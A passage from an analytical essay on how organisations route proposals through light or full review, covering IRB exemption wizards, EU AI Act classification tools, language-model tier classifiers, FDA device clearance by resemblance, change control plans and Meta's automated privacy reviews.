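The IRB's decision is also an imperfect standard. In the studies with full counts, pairs of US boards reviewing the same protocol agreed between 44 and 74 per cent of the time, so a form that agrees with boards in 81 per cent of cases may do about as well as another board, although the protocols in those studies may have been unusually hard to classify. When the wizard and a board both relied on an investigator's mistaken account of a study, their shared error counted as agreement in the pilot.

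### Putting the exclusions first

After the pilot, the designers moved all the disqualifying questions to the start. In a live demonstration, an investigator found out in under four minutes that their project was ineligible. The designers also restricted the tool to surveys, interviews, classroom research and the reuse of existing data, so that investigators had fewer categories to confuse. New explanations contrast terms that people mix up, such as "identifiable" and "private" information.

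To fill the gap on sensitive data, the new version asks about specific topics when a study collects identifiers: drug and alcohol use, explicit sexual behaviour, mental illness, criminal behaviour, immigration status and personal finances. A study that touches any of them goes to the IRB. This is an improvement because a researcher can say whether a survey asks about drug use more reliably than whether its answers are "sensitive". But a list covers only the topics someone thought to include. A survey recording which named employees want a trade union could get people fired, and it fits none of those six topics.

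The partnership then compared the revised form with the decisions of IRB staff. Temple University's *IRB Wizard*, a set of instructions for applicants, lists Harvard, Michigan and New York University among the other participants. Temple's researchers received an "unofficial determination" and a code to paste into their normal application, so a favourable result gave them no advantage. The same was probably true in the original pilot, where the IRB reviewed every study regardless of the wizard's result. Neither test could show how people answer when a favourable result lets them start the same day.

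### A working example at Iowa State

Iowa State University's *IRB Exempt Review Wizard* (2024) describes a form that automatically issues exemption certificates for simple projects such as anonymous surveys, interviews on non-sensitive topics and taste tests of ordinary food. A project cannot use the form if it involves children, prisoners, subordinates or undocumented immigrants, has outside funding or outside collaborators, builds a data repository for other researchers, or includes a team member with a conflict of interest. An excluded project may still be exempt, but a member of the IRB staff has to decide.

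The form contains only closed questions. The lead researcher and the head of department sign it, and the researcher then has 30 days to complete a second form describing the study in words. The researcher receives the certificate as soon as they submit that description, and the research may begin. Staff compare the description with the earlier answers and revoke the certificate if the two conflict or if they find that the study is ineligible.

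Suppose a psychologist wants to survey students about sleep and ticks "no" for sensitive topics, but the written description mentions a question about taking other people's prescription stimulants to stay awake. A reader would spot the contradiction at once, because the description shows what the survey asks, regardless of whether the researcher considers it sensitive. But the survey may already have gone out before anyone reads the description. If the researcher had also left the stimulant question out of the description, the reader would have found no contradiction.

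The university also picks some projects for monitoring after they start, which involves an online questionnaire and a short meeting. Researchers must go through the wizard again before making certain changes, and they must repeat the form every three years for every project.

Iowa State plans to scale back or drop the written check once staff have confirmed that the form works. That plan depends on the form staying as accurate as it was when staff measured it. But researchers share advice, and in a few years most of a department may know which answers produce a certificate. Without the written descriptions, the university could detect a drop in accuracy only through the projects it happened to monitor.

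Universities differ on when a person must check an exemption decision. The University of Oregon's *Exempt Self Assessment Tool Instructions* tell researchers to use a similar tool but not to start until staff have confirmed the exemption. UC Irvine's *Exempt Self-Determination & UROP* lets researchers decide for themselves whether a study fits one of several exempt categories, with no IRB review. They also complete the *Protocol Narrative Exempt Self-Determination*, a written account that quality-assurance staff can use to check the decision. Researchers keep later amendments in their own files unless a change would make the study ineligible. UC Irvine still requires limited IRB review for identifiable survey answers that could put participants at risk, the case the pilot's wizard handled badly.

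### A decision tree for the AI Act

The EU AI Act is harder to turn into a form than the exemption rules, because more of its terms require judgement. *Navigating the EU AI Act Maze using a Decision-Tree Approach* (Hanif, Constantino Torres and colleagues, 2024) presents a tree of 20 questions based on a draft of the Act, with at most 12 on any path. The draft had four tiers: prohibited, high-risk, limited-risk (mainly subject to transparency duties) and minimal-risk. The first question is, "Does it potentially cause significant harm to fundamental rights and Union values?"

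Sixteen people working in AI-related fields took part, seven of them with legal backgrounds. Each sorted four short cases using only the relevant parts of the draft, then four different cases using the tree. Four of the eight cases were obvious because the draft itself discusses them, and the other four came from academic papers that treat them as difficult. Hanif and colleagues scored accuracy only on the obvious cases because the difficult ones had no settled answer.

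On the obvious cases, accuracy rose from 65.6 per cent without the tree to 71.9 per cent with it. Eight people sorted each case under each condition, giving 32 answers per condition, so the number of correct answers rose from 21 to 23. That is weak evidence for the tree, and since everyone used it second, practice may also have helped. More notably, even with a purpose-built guide, people in the field got nine of 32 answers wrong on cases discussed in the law itself.

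Agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, rose from 0.32 to 0.44 on the obvious cases and fell from 0.23 to 0.09 on the unclear ones. All four values are far below the paper's minimum of 0.67 for even tentative conclusions. Among participants without legal training, agreement on the unclear cases fell to −0.03, about what random answers would produce. With so few ratings, the drop could be chance, but the decision tree could also plausibly have caused it. Two people who read the whole text can have different doubts and still settle on the same tier, but in a tree one different answer near the top puts them on separate branches.

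The most worrying result concerns a system that recognises patients' emotions, an obvious high-risk case. Nearly half of those who classified it with the tree chose limited risk, one tier too low. They reasoned that a system meant to help patients would not significantly breach anyone's rights, so they answered a question about harm partly on the basis of benefit. Perceived benefit also influenced how participants classified a device that detects truck drivers' fatigue and plays a sound to make them drive longer. Some thought it violated human dignity and should be prohibited, while others put it in the high-risk tier because it would benefit drivers and employers.

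Some participants were also biased towards stricter tiers. Several with a background in ethics tended to classify everything as prohibited. A form does not remove such differences if its questions depend on words like "significant". One participant, a lawyer, asked, "When does it become significant harm?"

The tree did save time for seven of the eight participants who had not known the draft, but it slowed all eight who had known it. An organisation could save time by giving the form to beginners and letting its experts work from the text, but the experts' accuracy was not high either. Participants with legal backgrounds gave 10 correct answers out of 14 on the obvious cases without the tree and 11 out of 14 with it.

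### Confident users at one large company

Hanif's participants sorted real-world cases, each described in one sentence, and some complained that they had to guess the system's purpose or the data it used. Schnitzer, Hoeving and Zillner (2025), in *Self-Service or Not?*, avoided that problem by asking people to classify AI systems they knew. The study used the final version of the Act and took place at a company with more than 100,000 employees. Eleven practitioners first used an online questionnaire while the researchers watched, and 67 others then used an improved version on their own.

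The observed sessions show how a well-informed person can make mistakes. The Act classifies some systems as high-risk because they are a "safety component" of a product, but it defines the term differently from the EU's Machinery Regulation. An engineer who knows the machinery definition may apply it and misclassify the system without noticing. Another question is whether any of 20 EU product laws requires an outside body to assess the system or the product it belongs to. Answering it takes far more detailed knowledge of each law than most practitioners could reasonably have. People also found it hard to classify systems that were still in development or had many functions.

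The form's wording also caused errors in the other direction, presumably putting systems in too heavy a tier. When asked about prohibited practices, several participants imagined how someone might misuse their system instead of considering what they intended it for, and often misclassified it as a result. In response to such problems, the researchers added definitions, worked examples and a prompt to describe the system's inputs, outputs, purpose and users before starting.

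The data from the 67 independent users cover how long they spent on each question, which help buttons they clicked and what they thought of the tool. Twenty-one reported difficulty with particular questions, and nine of those who explained their difficulty named the question about product laws. Users rated access to an expert very highly, but only six clicked the button for it. At least 15 of the 21 who reported difficulty therefore finished without opening the expert's contact details.

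None of this measures accuracy, because the study did not compare the 67 classifications with an independent expert's. Confidence is a poor substitute, since an engineer who applies the wrong definition of "safety component" can find the question easier than a careful colleague who knows that the definitions differ. A help text can also raise confidence without improving the answer. In the observed group, half of the ten who returned a follow-up questionnaire agreed that they felt confident using the tool by themselves. Without knowing how many of them were right, it is unclear whether they were too confident or not confident enough. Schnitzer and colleagues saw misclassifications during the observed sessions but did not report a rate.

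Still, an organisation can use the difficulty data to find questions that many users struggle with, then rewrite them or send everyone who reaches them to a specialist. But the data can't identify questions that people answer quickly and wrongly.

### Language models as classifiers

An organisation could also have a language model read the project description and assign the tier, instead of asking an engineer what "safety component" means. Davvetas, Papademas and colleagues (2026) tried this on 339 short scenarios in *AI Act Evaluation Benchmark*. For each scenario, a search program retrieved relevant articles of the Act, and a small open model, Mistral Small 3.2, chose one of four tiers.

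| Correct tier | Scenarios | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | 70 | 0.89 | 0.86 |
| High-risk | 86 | 0.88 | 0.82 |
| Limited | 84 | 0.88 | 0.51 |
| Minimal | 99 | 0.29 | 0.97 |

Recall is the share of a tier's scenarios that the model placed there, and precision is the share of its placements in a tier that were correct. A recall of 0.88 means that the model misplaced about 10 of the 86 high-risk scenarios. The miss rate for that tier was at most 12 per cent, and lower if some of the ten went up to the prohibited tier. The model erred towards caution on these scenarios, putting about 70 of the 99 minimal-risk ones in a heavier tier, mostly limited risk. Confusing minimal with limited risk would matter little to an organisation that gives both tiers light review.

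Davvetas and colleagues used a simple set-up and present the run as a demonstration of their dataset. The best models of late 2026 are much more capable than Mistral Small and would probably score higher. A higher score would not fix a separate problem with how the scenarios were produced.

Another language model wrote the scenarios after the researchers gave it the relevant legal text and told it which tier each batch should belong to. One prohibited example is a "hidden-audio influence platform" that nudges shoppers to buy high-margin products without their conscious awareness. A retailer proposing that system would probably call it personalised in-store audio. The generated scenarios also state their role, purpose, data and setting, whereas real descriptions leave things out, cover several uses at once or describe a product that will change before launch.

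The labels used as correct answers are uncertain too. Davvetas and colleagues found that some scenarios fell between tiers. For example, the dataset labels a system that manipulates social media to influence voters as high-risk, but it might be prohibited. They also define limited risk partly by the Act's article on data governance, although that article applies to high-risk systems. They acknowledge that legal experts still need to validate the dataset, so when the model disagrees with a label, the label may be wrong.

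In *Good Intentions, Risky Inventions*, Constantinides, Bogucka and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4 invent 138 uses of AI in phones and wearable devices and classify them under the AI Act. It placed 80 in the high-risk tier. Two specialists in mobile technology, a compliance expert and nine people with legal backgrounds judged the method more than 85 per cent accurate. This is stronger evidence than labels that no person has checked, but the figure does not separate uses placed in too high a tier from those placed in too low a tier. GPT-4 had also written the descriptions it classified, and each gave the use's domain, purpose, capability, user and the people affected. An applicant might leave out the people affected, or not know who they will be.

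A more realistic test would use applicants' original project descriptions for systems whose actual use investigators later established, including some that proved riskier than described. The test could then measure whether a model detects missing information and requests it, which could be more useful than choosing a tier from a complete description.

### The applicant's stake and the applicant's knowledge

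The main objection to letting applicants choose the tier is that they benefit from light review while any harm falls on other people. This can bias even honest applicants. The participants who thought emotion recognition would help patients chose a lower tier because they approved of the system's purpose, although they had nothing to gain from that choice. The people who build such a system have strong reasons to think well of it, and their deadlines give them a further reason to prefer light review.

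Defenders of self-classification reply that applicants know their own projects best. A reviewer who sees only the form depends on what the applicant wrote and may misread it. Applicants also make mistakes against their own interest. In *Suggestions for Improving Exempt Determinations by IRBs*, Christine DeLussey of the Children's Hospital of Philadelphia recalls that some investigators asked for expedited review when their study could have been exempt, while others asked for an exemption when they needed expedited review. The first mistake is hard to explain by self-interest and suggests that many applicants don't know the rules, but without counts nobody can tell whether the two mistakes are equally common.

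The reply is right about the facts of a project but not about its classification. The practitioners in Schnitzer's study knew their own systems but still could not tell which product laws applied. The lawyers in Hanif's study were more accurate than the other participants, but they lacked facts that a developer could easily have supplied. It therefore makes sense to ask applicants what the system does, what data it receives and who will rely on it, and to have someone else decide whether that amounts to a "safety component" or "significant harm". The redesigned exemption wizard partly does this by asking explicitly about drug use or immigration status.

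This division of labour reduces honest misunderstanding, but an applicant can still describe the project optimistically. A developer who expects employees to ask the benefits chatbot only about parental leave will report that it handles no health data, and the software will assign the wrong tier even if it works perfectly. Someone can later check factual answers like this one against the survey, the database or the chat logs, but it is much harder to show that a person was wrong to consider a risk insignificant.

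Making a form easier to understand can also make it easier to manipulate. Schnitzer's participants valued explanations of what each answer would lead to, including notices that a question would decide whether the system was prohibited. One of Hanif's participants liked seeing all the forbidden uses on one side of the tree. A hurried applicant can use the same information to see which answers to avoid. Hiding the consequences would make honest mistakes more likely, and teams that submit every month would soon learn them anyway.

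How much the incentive changes people's answers is unknown. The university pilot sent every study to an IRB anyway, Hanif's participants had no project at stake, and Schnitzer's study had no correct answers to compare with. The error rates from the first two therefore come from people who gained nothing by being optimistic, and the rates in live use could well be higher. An organisation with enough applicants could test this by telling a random half that a reviewer will read their description before they start, and the other half that a reviewer will read it a month after they start. If the second group reported noticeably fewer risks, the difference would be an estimate of how much the chance to start early changes their answers.

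## Templates, approval by resemblance, and changes after approval

A questionnaire sorts every proposal from scratch, even when it is nearly identical to earlier ones. An organisation can save more time by examining one case carefully and letting later cases rely on that work. It can write a fast-track template, which is a fixed list of conditions, and let any use that meets all of them start. Or it can let an applicant argue that a new use is similar enough to one that reviewers have already approved. The US clears most new medical devices by resemblance, and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI has a comparable rule for models similar to one already assessed.

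A fixed list stays the same however many uses reviewers check against it, but it can only stop problems that someone foresaw when writing it. Judging by resemblance is more flexible, since a reviewer can notice a difference that nobody thought to list. But each approval can serve as the comparison for the next one, so after several small steps, reviewers may approve a use they would have rejected if they had compared it with the original.

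### One template, three reuses

Suppose a hospital group's AI committee gives full review to a tool that summarises policy memos and meeting minutes for office staff. The committee then issues a template called "internal document summaries" with five conditions:

1. Only employees use the tool, on documents they already have permission to open.
2. The documents contain no information about anyone's health.
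3. Nobody uses the summaries to select, rank or assess people.
4. The tool can only display text, and cannot send, change or delete anything.
5. Every summary links to the original document.

In March a ward manager starts using the tool to summarise patients' medical records at shift changes. In June the recruitment office starts using it to rank job applicants. In September the recruiters connect it to an email account, so that it can invite the top-ranked applicants to interview and reject the rest.

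| Reuse | Why it looks like the previous use | Condition that should have stopped it |
|---|---|---|
| Medical records | Same tool, same staff, documents they may already open | 2: no health information |
| Ranking job applicants | The tool already summarises files about individuals | 3: no selecting or ranking people |
| Agent that sends email | Recruiters already act on the ranking | 4: display text only |

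By September the software could reject applications that nobody had read. Each department could truthfully say that its use differed in only one main respect from one already running. But anyone comparing the September tool with the one the committee examined would have seen at once that it was no longer an internal document summariser.

A use that breaks a condition needs its own review, but it may still be acceptable. The committee might approve the ward's use, provided that nurses check allergies and doses against the full record. That approval should apply only to the ward. If the committee instead deleted the second condition from the template, every department could summarise health records without the nurses' check.

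Like the factual questions on a good form, these conditions work because they are specific. If the template had required only "low-risk documents", the ward manager could have decided that a summary for trained nurses qualified.

### Ethics approval before the disaster

Disaster researchers need to collect some evidence before it disappears, but an IRB can take weeks to approve a study. *Getting Interdisciplinary Teams into the Field* (Peek, Tobin and colleagues, 2021) describes how a large team of engineers and social scientists prepared for this delay. The team sent Colorado State University's IRB a core protocol with placeholders for the location, the number of participants and the specific research questions. The full board approved it in spring 2016, on the understanding that the team would submit an amendment for each disaster. The board agreed to decide on amendments within 48 hours.

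The team tried the arrangement in Joplin, Missouri, five years after a tornado struck the city, and the IRB approved the amendment four days after the team submitted it. After Hurricane Matthew flooded Lumberton, North Carolina, in October 2016, approval took seven days, including the team's revisions. Peek and colleagues cite a median of 39 days for a full review. The team entered Lumberton 50 days after the hurricane's landfall, so IRB approval took only about a seventh of that time.

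The US National Institutes of Health has a similar arrangement. One of its boards provisionally approved a general disaster protocol in May 2015, according to *Integrating Health Research into Disaster Response*. Final approval requires an expedited amendment that specifies the type of disaster, the sample size, the exposures and health effects of interest, the questionnaires and the procedures. Templates can also speed up the review of entirely new studies. *Human Research Protections during Emergencies*, a literature review, reports that the World Health Organization's ethics committee reviewed Ebola protocols within six days of submission with the help of templated materials.

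These arrangements are safer than the hospital group's template because a reviewer still reads about each new case before it starts. The full board examines everything that will stay the same, so the later reviewer can concentrate on the details that fill the placeholders. But the board has to keep someone available at short notice, and *Institutional Review Board Preparedness for Disaster Research* warns that urgency can lead to errors and oversights. Two amendments from one experienced team show that the method can be fast, but they are weak evidence of how often a hurried reviewer would miss a study that should go back to the full board.

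### The exclusion used for the Deepwater Horizon well

US environmental law has a fast track with fixed conditions, where individual cases often get much less checking. Federal agencies must study the environmental effects of major decisions in advance, but an agency can define categories of action that normally have no significant effect. These categories are called categorical exclusions, and an action in one of them needs no environmental study of its own unless an exception applies.

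In April 2009 the Minerals Management Service, which then regulated offshore drilling, used a categorical exclusion to approve BP's plan to explore for oil at the Macondo site in the Gulf of Mexico. A year later the well blew out, destroying the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig, killing 11 workers and causing the largest marine oil spill in US history. The presidential commission that investigated the disaster concluded that the agency had done no meaningful review of the well's potential environmental effects.

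The exclusion covered most exploration plans in the central and western Gulf, and it dated from the 1980s, before drilling in very deep water became common. It had exceptions, including ones for "relatively untested deep water" and for new or unusual technology. The Macondo well lay under about 1,500 metres of water. By 2009 companies had drilled many wells at such depths, so an official could reasonably say that the water was no longer untested. But companies had much less experience of stopping blowouts at those depths, and BP needed 87 days to stop the one at Macondo. A numerical limit, such as a maximum depth, would have left less room for interpretation.

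The agency also relied on broader studies it had done before leasing that part of the Gulf. In those studies it had assumed spills far smaller than the one that followed, so every plan approved under the exclusion relied on the same mistaken assumption. The agency had a strong reason to use the exclusion, because the law gave it only 30 days to decide on an exploration plan, too little time for a full environmental study.

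A full study might not have prevented the blowout. Environmental reviewers do not normally inspect a well's cement, and they might have repeated the earlier assumptions about spills. But they could have asked what BP would do if a well at that depth could not be closed. In August 2010 the Interior Department announced that it would restrict the use of categorical exclusions for deepwater drilling.

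### Medical devices cleared by resemblance

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) sorts medical devices into three classes by risk. Tongue depressors are in class I, powered wheelchairs in class II and implantable pacemakers in class III. A class III device normally needs premarket approval. To get it, the manufacturer must provide reasonable assurance that the device is safe and effective, usually through a clinical trial. Most class II devices go through a lighter route called 510(k). The manufacturer only has to show that the device is substantially equivalent to one already on the market, known as the predicate, and often does so with laboratory tests alone.

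The predicate may have reached the market by resembling an earlier device. Some of these chains go back to products sold before 1976, when Congress created the current system. *The regulatory ancestral network of surgical meshes* traces 183 descendants to one such product, Mersilene Mesh. Eleven meshes had more than 100 descendants each, and FDA's public records contained no clinical data for any of them. Some manufacturers may have had data outside those records, but a doctor or patient could not have checked.

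Alshahrani (2026), in *Growth, Specialty Distribution, and Regulatory Pathways of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices*, counted 1,614 authorisations on FDA's list of AI-enabled devices up to June 2026, of which 96.2 per cent were 510(k) clearances. Another 40 were granted through De Novo, a route for low- and moderate-risk devices that have no predicate. Twenty-two of those grants created product categories in which FDA later cleared 181 more devices, or about eight for each grant. A first review, whether careful or mistaken, can therefore affect many later devices.

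*FDA-cleared artificial intelligence and machine learning-based medical devices* (2023), by Muehlematter, Bluethgen and Vokinger, found that more than a third of the AI devices cleared between 2019 and 2021 had a non-AI device as their immediate predecessor. The AI's task also changed frequently along the chains of predecessors, especially in radiology. This is a real counterpart to the hospital group's summariser, although the article does not show that any particular change harmed patients.

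The pattern continued in 2024. Almarie, Gonzalez-Gonzalez and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration*, identified 141 different predicates for that year's AI devices, and 50 of them were not on FDA's AI list. FDA acknowledges that the list is incomplete, so a few of the 50 may contain AI. Resemblance to a conventional device is weak evidence for approving an AI system because the two can fail in different ways. A program that learned from one hospital's scans may perform badly on scans from another hospital's machines, and tests designed for its rule-based predecessor might not cover that problem.

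Manufacturers have good reason to look for a predicate. Almarie and colleagues report a median review time of 151 days for 510(k) devices and 372 days for De Novo devices. Some of that gap must reflect the greater novelty of De Novo devices, but a company that can plausibly claim resemblance may still reach the market about seven months sooner.

### What recalls can show

Critics of the 510(k) route often point out that its devices account for most recalls. In *Risk of Recall Among Medical Devices*, Dubin, Simon and colleagues (2021) followed the devices that entered the market by either route between 2008 and 2017.

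| Route | Devices | Recalled at least once | Recalled for the most serious reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| 510(k) | 28,246 | 3,012 (10.7%) | 216 (0.8%) |
| Premarket approval | 310 | 84 (27.1%) | 16 (5.2%) |

Devices from the 510(k) route made up 97 per cent of recalled devices, but also 99 per cent of all devices. After allowing for time on the market, fully reviewed devices were 2.7 times as likely to be recalled at any given moment, and 7.3 times as likely to have the most serious kind of recall. Some earlier studies had found that 510(k) devices were more likely to be recalled, by factors of up to nearly 12. Dubin and colleagues suspect that many of these studies simply counted recalls, and that some counted each modification of a fully reviewed device as a new device, which would make full review look safer.

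Devices in full review would probably have more serious recalls even if the review worked well, because a faulty pacemaker can kill, while most faults in a wheelchair are less serious. They are also more often studied after approval, which makes faults more likely to come to light. These results therefore do not mean that full review makes devices more dangerous, and a low recall rate in the 510(k) tier does not prove that FDA sorted the devices correctly. A company that compared AI incidents across its own tiers would also have to account for differences in severity and detection.

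Recalls are also a poor measure of harm. The manufacturer of Essure, a sterilisation implant that had raised major safety concerns, withdrew it from the market without a formal recall. Dubin and colleagues judge that a metal hip implant recalled in the middle category of seriousness did much more damage to public health than a surgical stapler recalled in the most serious category.

There is somewhat more direct evidence that high-risk devices went through the lighter route. *How Does Medical Device Regulation Perform in the United States and the European Union*, a systematic review, cites a government audit which found that FDA cleared 228 class III devices through 510(k) between 2003 and 2007. It also describes a study of 113 of the most serious recalls, 80 of which involved 510(k) devices, including 13 in class III. The law let some older types of class III device use the lighter route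 until FDA demanded full applications, so these devices were not necessarily under-classified. The auditors concluded that FDA should either move such devices to a lower class or require full approval.

Recalls can also show whether a device's problems recur in later devices cleared for resembling it. *Use of Recalled Devices in New Device Authorizations* (2023) examined 510(k) devices with the most serious kind of recall. Of 127 whose predicates the researchers could identify, 56 had relied on a predicate with the same kind of recall. Devices cleared on the basis of such a predicate were 6.4 times as likely as matched devices to have a serious recall themselves. US rules allow manufacturers to use recalled predicates and, according to the University of Minnesota's description of related research, do not require them to disclose that a predicate has an ongoing recall.

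Henry, a critic quoted by the regulatory professionals' society RAPS (2023), objects that a recall can result from unforeseen events or a change made after clearance, so the original design may have been sound and a device that copied it could be sound too. The matched comparison also can't rule out that both devices belonged to an unusually risky type. But a reviewer can use the finding without settling the cause, because a recalled predicate is a good reason to ask the manufacturer whether the new device shares the fault.

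An old predicate may be less worrying than a recalled one. MedTech Dive reports on a study in which new devices citing predicates with three or more ongoing recalls were 81.2 per cent more likely than average to be recalled themselves, while devices citing older predicates were less likely to be recalled. An old device that is still in use has a track record, which gives some reassurance about close copies but less about a device that resembles it only through a long series of changes.

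The recall numbers for AI devices are small. *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Ren, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) found that 43 of 903 devices had been recalled. The most commonly reported problems with the recalled devices concerned how people used them. The recall rate was 7.8 per cent for devices without a clinical performance study and 2.6 per cent for those with one, although the link was much less certain after adjustment for other differences. *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee, Kramer and colleagues, 2025) counted 182 recalls of 60 devices, with 43 per cent of the recalls occurring within a year of clearance. Publicly traded companies made 53 per cent of the AI devices and accounted for 92 per cent of the recalls. Lee and colleagues suggest that investors may push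 these companies to launch too early, but the companies' products may also be more widely used, which gives faults more chances to appear.

### When an approved use changes

Even a correct tier decision can become outdated. A system may get new users, new data, a new model or new tools. Manufacturers also sometimes promote uses that the approval never covered. Almarie and colleagues cite a review in which nearly a fifth of AI devices on the US market were described as having capabilities missing from their cleared uses.

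Medical devices provide some evidence about repeated small changes. After a device receives premarket approval, its manufacturer can modify it by filing a supplement to the original application. Dubin, Enriquez and colleagues (2023), in *Risk of Recall Associated With Modifications to High-risk Medical Devices*, counted 10,776 supplements for 373 devices. Only 1.2 per cent were of the type that requires clinical data, and about two-thirds concerned manufacturing processes. Each additional supplement per year was associated with a 28 per cent higher risk of recall.

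The supplements may not have caused the recalls. A heavily used device will probably be modified more often and also show more faults, and a manufacturer may file supplements to fix a device that already has problems. But in some cases a modification clearly mattered. Two heart-defibrillator leads, Sprint Fidelis and Riata, reached patients through supplements to devices that FDA had first approved in the mid-1990s. Both had high failure rates and were linked to several deaths, and their manufacturers recalled them after hundreds of thousands of people had received them.

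### The end of routine continuing review

A simple way to catch changes is to review every approved project once a year. US research boards used to do this for all non-exempt studies. The revised Common Rule took effect in July 2018 and became compulsory in January 2019. It ended the yearly review requirement for studies that qualify for expedited review, which covers most minimal-risk research outside the exempt tier. Full-board studies also leave the yearly cycle once researchers are only analysing data or collecting results from patients' ordinary care. A board can still require yearly review of any of these studies, but it must record why.

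Researchers with non-exempt studies must still get approval before changing them, unless they need to remove an immediate hazard. The revision therefore replaced a fixed review date with a duty to report changes. This saves work when nothing has changed, but it depends on researchers recognising which changes matter. Texas A&M University-San Antonio's *Post Approval Monitoring Program for the Protection of Human Subjects in Research* warns that a change that seems trivial to researchers may still concern the board. Its list of common findings in exempt studies includes newly added children or prisoners, different survey topics, and names still attached to data. The list has no counts, so it shows what kinds of change go unreported but not how often.

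Nobody seems to have measured how many such changes the old yearly reviews caught. Tsan's figures on serious harms show no trend, which is only mildly reassuring because a moderate increase in unreported changes would probably not show up in them.

Dropping a yearly check could save reviewers a lot of time at a company with many AI uses. In the earlier example of 10,000 launches, 8,650 went to light review. Checking each of these for 15 minutes a year would take about 2,160 hours, somewhat more than a full-time reviewer works in a year. Most of those hours would go to uses that had not changed, and 15 minutes might not be enough to spot the ones that had.

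### Agreeing on changes in advance

FDA's third option for AI devices is to approve certain changes before the manufacturer makes them. FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024, updated August 2025) describes a plan with three parts. First, the manufacturer lists the specific changes it expects to make. Second, it sets out how it will develop, test and release each one, including the results the new version must achieve. Third, it assesses the benefits and risks of the changes and explains how it will limit the risks.

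FDA reviews the plan together with the device. The manufacturer can later make a listed change without a new application if it follows the agreed method and the new version passes the tests. Releasing a version that fails, or making a significant change outside the plan, would probably require a new application. FDA recommends keeping the list short and specific. Changes to the plan itself generally need another review.

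*Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* describes an update made this way to Fibresolve, a program that helps diagnose a lung-scarring disease. The new version had to meet the accuracy targets set for the original, and no patient's data could appear in both the training and test sets. It also had to perform no worse than the previous version in subgroups of patients. These conditions are useful for any model update, and the subgroup condition matters because a better average can hide a decline in one group.

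US law also guards against one form of drift. When a manufacturer uses a device with a change plan as a predicate, it must compare its new device with the version that FDA reviewed before any changes under the plan. But once FDA clears the modified version in a later application, that version can become a predicate too.

The EU AI Act contains a similar exception. A high-risk system normally needs a new assessment after a substantial modification, but not for changes the provider defined in advance and documented in the original assessment. *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* points out that the Act does not specify how precisely the provider must define these changes. A provider that wrote "periodic improvements to the model" could claim that this covered almost any update, while a regulator might accept only named changes with fixed tests.

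Such plans can't cover changes that nobody anticipated. *The proposed reform of the Medical Device Regulation* argues that this is a serious limitation for innovative AI devices, whose developers often don't know in advance what they will want to change. Few manufacturers have used the plans so far. Almarie and colleagues found them in the public summaries of 28 of the 168 AI devices authorised in 2024, although FDA didn't issue its final guidance until December of that year.

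The hospital group could write a plan for its summariser that allows a newer model to replace the old one if it omits no more key facts than the old one from a fixed set of 200 memos and minutes. The plan should not list "additional document types" as an approved change, because that would let in medical records without a review of the risks to patients.

### Which changes should reopen the tier decision

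A change should reopen the decision if it could alter one of the answers that put the use in its tier. For the summariser, a new screen layout would not do that, but access to patient records would. The following triggers for AI uses in general are based on the same test.

| Change | Reopen the decision when | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Users or people affected | The system reaches a group that the approved description left out | A short check for each new group |
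| Data | It receives a new kind of personal or confidential data | A short check, then often full review |
| Purpose | People start using its output to decide about individuals | Full review, and a search for uses nobody reported |
| Model | The new version fails a fixed test or has new abilities | Building a test and running it for every version |
| Tools | It gains the ability to send, buy, change or delete something | Frequent checks where teams often add tools |
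| Many small changes | A set number of changes or a set period has passed | A regular comparison with the version first approved |

Reviewers can reopen a decision without repeating the whole review. They can first check whether the tier still fits, and many changes will need only that check. Changes that need full review will take longer. At the median academic institution in AAHRPP's figures, full committee review took 43.5 days, but Colorado State's board approved its two disaster amendments in four and seven days because it already knew the rest of the protocol. A company could save time in a similar way by keeping a clear record of what the first reviewers examined.

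Model updates take more review time than any other trigger if every new version reopens every use. Suppose the hospital group has 300 approved uses of one supplier's model, and the supplier replaces it four times a year. At 20 minutes per use, the reviews would take 400 hours a year. Running shared tests once per version would take much less time and would probably catch more problems, since a reviewer cannot judge a new model's accuracy from a description. Uses that depend on unusual data would still need their own tests.

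For new tools, a stricter trigger is worth the extra reviews. A summariser that gains email access can act on its own mistakes before anyone reads them, even if its model, data and users stay the same. The group could avoid some of these reviews by approving a narrow permission in advance, such as saving drafts that only an employee can send. The template's fourth condition would then have to name that permission exactly, because "email access" would also cover automatic rejections.

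The last trigger in the table covers changes that look harmless individually. The reviewer should compare the current use with the version that the committee first examined, as US law requires for devices with change plans. In the summariser's case, a six-month check in July would have found both the medical records and the ranking of applicants, two months before the email account was connected. A yearly check would have come too late for every applicant the system rejected that autumn.

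Software can handle some triggers automatically. It can block a new data connection or email permission until someone approves it, and record when the supplier changes the model. A new purpose is much harder to detect, because a recruiter can paste applications into an approved summariser without changing any setting. The group would have to ask its staff what they use the tool for, or check a sample of approved uses.

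## How AI companies route launches and models

Meta carries out tens of thousands of risk and compliance reviews a year, and AI does the first pass on most of them. A hospital group with one summariser, by contrast, can send each new use back to its committee. Companies that build large AI models also decide at each release whether to assess the new model from the start or rely on work they did for an earlier one. An error in that decision can affect more products than an error about a single use, because many products may run on the same model.

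### Meta's instant decisions

For years, people carried out almost all of Meta's reviews of new features, and an update could not reach users until they approved it. NPR's *Meta plans to replace humans with AI to assess privacy*, a May 2025 report based on internal company documents, describes a new process with four steps:

1. The product team completes a questionnaire about the project.
2. In most cases an AI system returns an "instant decision", which identifies the areas of risk and lists requirements for dealing with them.
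3. The team confirms that it has met the requirements.
4. The team launches the product.

People still review some projects, such as those that involve new risks or whose teams want more feedback, but no longer by default. The product team decides whether its project gets this review, and it also describes the project and certifies its own compliance.

The first of these tasks has the weaknesses of any self-completed questionnaire. Spotting a new risk may be even harder, because a team has to know which risks the company has already dealt with. Zvika Krieger, Meta's director of responsible innovation until 2022, told NPR that most product managers and engineers are not privacy experts and that some earlier self-assessments had become box-ticking exercises that missed significant risks. Meta also judges product teams partly on how quickly they launch.

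Suppose a team changes how an app suggests accounts to follow, so that it suggests people who live nearby more often. The team describes this as a ranking update that uses data the company already holds. The software requires the feature to respect blocked accounts and location settings, the team confirms that it does, and the change goes live. A reviewer with experience in child safety might have asked whether adults could now find teenagers in their neighbourhood. The team had no reason to request that reviewer, since it was familiar with both account suggestions and location data.

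### What Meta means by low-risk

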